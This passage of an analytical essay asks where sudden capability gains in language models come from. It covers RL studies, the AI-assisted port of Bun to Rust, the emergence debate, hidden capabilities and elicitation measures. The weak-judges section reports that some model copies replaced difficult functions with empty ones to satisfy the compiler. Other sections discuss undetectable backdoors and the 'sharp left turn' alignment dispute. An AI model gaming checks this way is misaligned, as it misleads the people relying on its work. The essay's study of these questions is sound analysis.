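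Lucky guesses can inflate such figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on the hardest problems. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five out of six. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where random guessing is unlikely to pass the tests. Their evidence that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions is weaker, because they checked this on only two problems.

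Specifying which of 256 attempts is best (the address) takes at most 8 bits, while specifying a correct solution of several hundred tokens (the content) takes far more. The base model must therefore supply most of the solution, either from memory or by working it out. But whether a model "can already solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce every solution, and Yue and colleagues make the same point about very large values of *k*.

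Sharpening old skills can also add a new one. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 99 percent, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. None of the steps is new, but the model now routinely produces a solution it almost never reached before. That solution can then serve as one step in a longer one.

A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information. At 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, the 450 steps in the table supplied at most about 460,000 bits. Some of the improvement may not depend on this information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must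 have come from habits already in the weights. Random rewards did not reliably help models from other families.

### Evidence for new combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a different conclusion from Yue and colleagues. They taught a model artificial functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string, and another might double each letter. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to do this for pairs it had not practised and for chains of more than two functions. Next-token prediction training on the same data did not have this effect.

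The chaining skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's separate operations. But when reinforcement learning used only single functions, the model did not learn to combine them. Yuan and colleagues also argue that pass@k comparisons are pessimistic because they mostly use tasks the base model already does well on when given many attempts.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report the opposite result on combining skills. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic with 11 numbers under scrambled names. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The solutions in the first stage of training worked through the operations forwards, backwards, or in a mixture of both.

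After that stage, all three models got about 80 percent right on problems with two to five operations. They then went through reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. On these longer problems, the model that had seen only forward solutions reached 58.3 percent, the one that had seen only backward solutions reached 50.8, and the one that had seen both reached 95.7, mainly because it learned which method suits which kind of problem. That rule can be specified in two bits, one for each kind of problem, and most of the switch to it happened within about 40 training steps.

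Reinforcement learning also improved the methods themselves. The backward-only model went from 38.9 to 96.0 percent on the longer problems that its method suits. It did not improve when it practised only on problems as short as those it had already seen. Neither single-method model made real progress on problems that needed the other method.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested chains of three to five small problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. If the first stage had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to the longer chains. Without such examples, reinforcement learning had no effect, even though the model could solve the separate parts. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The starting point may explain the difference, because a model that almost never gets a whole chain right receives almost no reward. Yuan and colleagues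 found that practice on simple combinations was enough, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning with chains of at least three.

Other studies fit this explanation. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on these skills, but they mostly failed when a problem needed two skills together and stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks helps with the separate skills, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks.

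*Composition-RL* (2026) built training problems by chaining questions, so that the answer to one appears in the next. After practice on chains of two, models with 4 to 30 billion weights did much better on chains of three than models trained on single questions. The smallest model's score rose from 40.3 to 69.4 percent, and the largest's from 58.5 to 78.4. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a number puzzle called Countdown. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but they remained weak on expressions with most of the calculation in the right-hand part.

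Longer training may matter too. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems. The model's one-attempt score rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, and it solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. But the starting model was distilled from a much stronger one, and Yue and colleagues found that distillation does widen the range of problems a model can solve. The result therefore shows what long training can add to a model that has already been distilled.

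Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning often selects and sharpens what a model can already do, and that it can also build longer combinations if the model sometimes succeeds at shorter ones. There is little evidence so far that reinforcement learning produces a new kind of method when the model had nothing like it before.

### A port of half a million lines

A loop can also build something outside the model while the weights stay the same. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

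The request "Rewrite Bun in Rust" takes only a few tokens, but Sumner says he began the rewrite by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded this in a table. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections.

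According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this first translation took about two days, and none of the code worked yet. The Rust compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Once the program ran, they worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23.

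| Source of information | What it supplied | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The Zig source code | What Bun does, in full detail | 535,496 lines |
| The model's weights | Knowledge of Zig, Rust and programming | Not published |
| Sumner's instructions | The plan, the translation rules and corrections along the way | Three hours of discussion, then supervision for most of 11 days |
| The Rust compiler | The place and type of each error it could detect | About 16,000 errors in the main list |
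| The test suite | Examples of correct behaviour | 60,624 tests on one system, with about 1.4 million checks |

If a line of code averages ten tokens, the Zig source could hold up to 91 million bits, more than half a million times as many as a ten-token prompt. Most of what is specific to Bun came from that source. The existing tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. The compiler and the tests apply fixed rules to the code, so a copy of the model with unlimited time could in principle have predicted their results. In practice, running them saved the model a huge amount of work and caught errors it had missed.

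The copies in the loop wrote 690 million tokens, and the final change added about a million lines. At ten tokens per line, they wrote almost 70 times as much as they kept. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

The developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the published Claude Code program, which runs on Bun. This is independent evidence that the new version is in use, but it doesn't show that the new version is free of mistakes.

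### Weak judges, growing errors and lost variety

A loop improves only what its judge can measure. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, some copies of the model replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepted. Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this. Even after the whole test suite passed, users and developers found 19 new faults.

One of these faults came from a line of code that does its work inside a check. Zig runs the check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the release version, along with the work inside it. The code looked almost the same in both languages and worked in the version that developers use for testing. Another fault came from a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than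 some real projects had. No test covered these cases, so no amount of repetition would have fixed them.

More attempts don't make up for a weak test. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 100, and that one attempt in 10,000 is right. Out of 10,000 attempts, about one right answer and 100 wrong ones pass. A million attempts give the same proportion, so a model trained on the accepted answers would learn mostly from wrong ones. Passing the test multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 100, a gain of about 6.6 bits. Raising the odds further takes a test that makes different mistakes.

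Errors also build up from round to round. Suppose that in iterated amplification each small answer is right 99 percent of the time, and a question needs all ten of its parts to be right. The final answer is then right 90 percent of the time. With another level, and so 100 small answers, this falls to 37 percent, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004 percent. A long process therefore needs checks along the way. The Bun port had them at every stage. R-Zero, which relied on the model's own majority answers, shows what can happen without an independent check.

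Finally, selection needs variety, because choosing among 1,024 identical candidates adds no information. In Yue and colleagues' run, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent as training went on, which suggests that the model was trying fewer approaches. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues report a more extreme loss of variety. They trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one, without selecting for quality. Rare content disappeared first, and the text got steadily worse. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data made the damage much smaller.

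### What has to be in place before the trigger

The original claim, that a short trigger must select something the weights already encode, is true only in a weaker form for processes like these. The finished result does not have to exist anywhere beforehand, but there must already be a learner that can produce useful variations, a loop that saves improvements, and a way to judge success. These can be in the weights or around them, for instance in a training program, a compiler or an immune system.

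A trigger can refer to these things without containing them. The short trigger "Keep going until the tests pass" achieves nothing if there are no tests or no way to run them. Some of the parts can fit in a prompt. For example, the definition of a prime number is enough to check answers to one kind of problem, and a model that can work from its own notes may need little else.

The learner also needs little prior knowledge of the subject. AlphaZero's network started with random weights, which encoded nothing about chess. Language models have so far relied much more on what they learned in pre-training, partly because a random string of tokens almost never solves a problem and so almost never receives a reward.

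The loop also has to store what it builds. AlphaZero stored what it learned in its weights. Sumner describes no training of the model during the port, so the Rust version of Bun, the guide and the corrected instructions were built up entirely in files. Without those files, a new copy of the same model would have had to start again from the Zig code.

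## What a sudden change in behaviour shows about where the capability was

A sudden improvement can come from the weights, the trigger, the surroundings, or work that the model does after the trigger. Five conditions together rule out every source except the weights:

1. The trigger is short, at most a few hundred bits.
2. Whoever found the trigger did so cheaply, so it cannot hold the result of a long search.
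3. The change is immediate, and the model spends no longer on each answer than it did before.
4. Nothing else comes in from outside, such as data, tools, feedback or a person who picks the best outputs.
5. The model does well on far more cases than the trigger could spell out, and no short rule would give the answers in the time available.

If all five conditions hold, the capability was already in the weights. Training must have put it there, because the weights' random initial values contain almost no information about any task. The fifth condition mentions short rules because a trigger can state a definition, such as that of a prime number, and the model can work out the rest.

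When its conditions hold, the rule shows that the capability was in the weights, but not whether it was stored as a finished mechanism or as parts that the model combines on the spot. If a condition fails, the capability may or may not have been there.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions about the meanings of rare Welsh words, each with four options, and gets 31 percent right. Someone puts "Answer as a Welsh teacher would." in front of every question, and the score rises to 84 percent. It is the second phrase they have tried. With or without the phrase, the model answers with a single letter and has no tools. The phrase is about eight tokens long, so it carries at most 136 bits of information. The meanings of words follow no short rule, and getting 84 percent of 2,000 such answers right takes at least 2,200 bits. All five conditions hold, so the model's weights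 already contained a good deal of Welsh vocabulary.

In another case, someone tells an agent, a model that can run programs and use the web, to learn to forecast floods on a certain river. After a week its forecasts are much better. The request was short, took no effort to find and contained no forecasts. But the change took a week, in which an agent writing 50 tokens per second can produce 30 million tokens. The agent also took in outside information by downloading twenty years of water levels. Testing a fresh copy of the model without the agent's files would show how much of the improvement lies in those files. If the copy forecasts as badly as the agent did on the first day, the weights supplied the ability to program and analyse data, and the week's work supplied the rest.

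Finally, suppose a model receives the 300-page manual of a machine that went on sale after its training ended, and it immediately answers questions about repairs, without using tools or taking extra time. This time the trigger is too long for the sudden change to show that the model already had the answers. At 400 words a page, the manual comes to about 150,000 tokens, or up to 2.5 million bits, and it contains most of the answers, along with the results of months of engineering. We could test whether the model relies on the manual by changing a bolt setting in it and checking whether the model repeats the altered figure.

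### Jumps that come from the scoring

The rule assumes that the behaviour really jumped. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these jumps are produced by the way the abilities are scored.

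Their explanation starts with a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*. If all *L* tokens must be right for the answer to count, and each token is independent of the others, the model scores about *p* to the power of *L*. For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 50 to 70 percent lifts the score from 3 to 17 percent, and raising it to 90 percent lifts the score to 59 percent. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though per-token accuracy grows steadily.

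Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give an answer full marks or none.

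These comparisons are between models with different weights, not between one model with and without a trigger. But all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a trigger's effect in the same way. A phrase may seem to give the model a new ability to solve long problems when it has only made the model more reliable at steps it could usually do already.

Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same data. They compared the models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Whatever the model's size, accuracy on MMLU stayed at the guessing level of 25 percent until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it rose. The probability the models gave to the right option, a continuous measure,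 began to rise at a similar loss.

One disagreement between the two sides is about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in the LaMDA models disappeared under this score. In Du and colleagues' tests, the score also improved before the turning point, but they argue that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task.

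*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained the same way from different random starting points. On an addition task, the results fall into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes the claim that changing the metric removes the jumps in performance, citing counterexamples that include translation between French and English.

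The choice of metric therefore explains many reported jumps, but probably not all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still cannot say which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. When a prompt causes a jump, an evaluator can at least rescore the same answers with partial credit before concluding that a new mechanism has become active.

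### Present but hard to find

Even when all five conditions hold, we can infer little from the rule about the mechanism itself, which need not be in one place. The fruit fly's *eyeless* is a single gene, but many others help to build the eye. A short trigger can likewise start a computation spread across every layer of a model.

The mechanism behind the change may never have run before. Training shapes the parts of a network by using them, but a model can combine those parts for the first time in response to a trigger. The result also doesn't have to be something anyone intended. Developers train a model to predict text, and it learns whatever helps with that, including skills nobody thought to test.

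People who have a model's weights may still be unable to find the mechanism in them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a behaviour in certain kinds of model so that no practical inspection will detect it.

Testing has similar limits. An evaluator who tries a million ten-token prompts has tried about one in 10⁴⁵ of the possible ones. Nearly all the rest are gibberish, but far more than a million make sense. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have brought out hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release.

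A failed search for a hidden ability is evidence that the ability is absent if the search method usually works. Suppose a method recovers the hidden ability in nine out of ten password-locked models and never reports an ability that is not there. An evaluator who thinks a new model has a 50 percent chance of having the ability should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if the method finds nothing. But this is only reasonable if the new model's ability would be no harder to bring out than those in the locked models.

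### The dispute over a "sharp left turn"

How much capability can appear at once matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that at some point an AI system will start to work very well far outside the situations it was trained on. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without having been trained on its most impressive feats. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time, and he calls this a "sharp left turn".

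Soares argues that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so systems tend to converge on general competence, but that nothing comparable pulls their goals towards what people want. He mainly compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants. Once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of adopting that criterion as their goal. Humans also became far more capable than other animals, although evolution never selected anyone for building rockets. He adds that he is not talking about systems that improve themselves, since humans outdid other animals without redesigning their own brains.

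Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human case differently. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learned during its life is lost when it dies. Culture let humans pass on knowledge as well. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning survives, Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

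On this account, humans advanced suddenly because a huge amount of learning had been going to waste and then began to accumulate. AI developers, by contrast, use most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the result. Pope concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden gain in general ability without a matching increase in training data. He still thinks fast progress is possible if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human case and expects most alignment methods to keep working.

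*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that knowing the mechanism behind one event is no reason to stop using evolution as a comparison altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most historical analogies. Pope also needs to explain why human culture accumulated so much more than chimpanzee culture, since chimpanzees pass on some learned behaviour too. A modest change in the brain might be part of the answer, which would support Soares's argument.

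The selection argument supports Pope on one point. A short trigger cannot give a fixed model a broad range of skills unless the information for them is already in its weights. If such a model suddenly becomes competent in many fields, the skills must have come from its training, from information it received later, or from a long computation. People can monitor each of these to some extent.

The argument also supports Soares's view, because a model's weights can contain a great deal of competence that goes unnoticed until a small change brings it out. Redirecting competence may also take far less information than creating it. Twenty bits can pick out one of a million goals, whereas the skills needed to pursue any of them may take billions of bits to specify. A small change could therefore alter what a capable system does without making it less capable. A small correction might also be enough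 to restore the intended goal, if developers could find that correction.

This argument cannot settle the dispute for either side, because it covers only fixed weights and short triggers. Training changes the weights, and both of Pope's routes to fast progress involve repeated cycles with new information. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous an AI system is and how closely people supervise it. Autonomous systems are also the most likely to fall outside the rule's conditions, since they can run for a long time and collect information for themselves.

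### Stating the effort behind a test

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. A test score is a lower bound on what the weights can support, because another prompt, tool or training method might do better. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a test set-up unless it states how the researchers elicited the performance.

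Part of that effort can be measured in bits. Suppose a team tries 4,096 prompts of up to 50 tokens and keeps the best one. That prompt contains at most 850 bits, and choosing it from the 4,096 added at most 12 bits. The team could then report that the model solves at least 60 percent of the problems with an 850-bit prompt, along with the number of prompts tried and the running time allowed. Bits alone would leave out too much. For example, finding the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained took far more information than those numbers contain.

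When the effort consists of training on examples, it is harder to say how much information the model took in, because it may already have been able to predict much of what they contain. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this:

EDL = Σᵢ (*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*)

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to encode the answer to example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L* is the average number it needs to encode the answer to a new example after training. If 100 answers take 300 bits during training and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new answer, the model absorbed 200 bits that are useful beyond the training examples. Random answers give an EDL of about zero, however long training lasts, because memorising them does not help with new examples.

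A few examples can be enough if the model already has a small set of candidate behaviours. An example that rules out all but one of 1,000 candidates removes about 10 bits of uncertainty. A yes/no answer can do this if the other 999 candidates predicted the opposite answer, although on average such an answer removes at most one bit.

*Bits That Count* reports that in real language models, a few bits in a single example often brought out much of a model's best performance, and that eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. The study also varied whether models had relevant knowledge beforehand, which most of the earlier experiments did not do. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights (160 to 1,600 bits, at 16 bits per weight) closed up to half of the gap between a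 pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

A small EDL is good evidence of elicitation but not proof, because a model that learns quickly could pick up a simple new skill from very few bits. Donoway and colleagues point out that the measure also depends on the training method. Learning the right answer format can also look like a gain in ability, so they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

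The type of training also does not show whether a capability already existed. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that imitation can do more than elicit existing abilities, and that reinforcement learning does not always create new ones.

### How scores grow with running time

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which measures how much capability a limit on running time hides. The results come from computer-security tasks in AISI's work with Irregular, a security company. Agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the first 10 million. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success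 rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. For security tasks, AISI also estimated the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, it rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, which made the trend in progress over the past year about 60 percent steeper.

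The model, its tools and its environment produced the new solutions together, much as they did in the port of Bun, so these gains don't show that the weights held a finished solution to every newly solved task. The agents had more time and could see from their environment whether a command had worked or an attack had failed. In a simulated network called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours to complete, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

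A brief test can miss most of this capability. In Levin complexity, a twentyfold increase in running time counts the same as only about 4.3 extra bits of program, yet the same increase lengthened AISI's estimated time horizon about sevenfold. AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person needs, and that a week's work takes billions of tokens. A budget of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails them may only have run out of tokens.

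Evaluators sometimes accept this limitation for the sake of comparison. AISI keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests because the latest models succeed so often without the cap that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. When AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens, the model's performance was still improving when the tokens ran out.

How tokens are used in a test also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives models 5 to 30 million tokens, summarises earlier work when it gets too long, and allows up to 999 submissions per attempt. If a model learns only whether each answer was accepted, it can gain at most about 10 bits from all those submissions. That is negligible for a long program, but it would be enough to find the answer to any multiple-choice question by elimination.

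More running time does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and smaller where feedback is poor or missing. It also cites results from METR, another evaluation organisation, which suggest that some software tasks do not benefit from ever larger budgets. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit than a single score from a short run, although better tools or a different prompt might still raise it.
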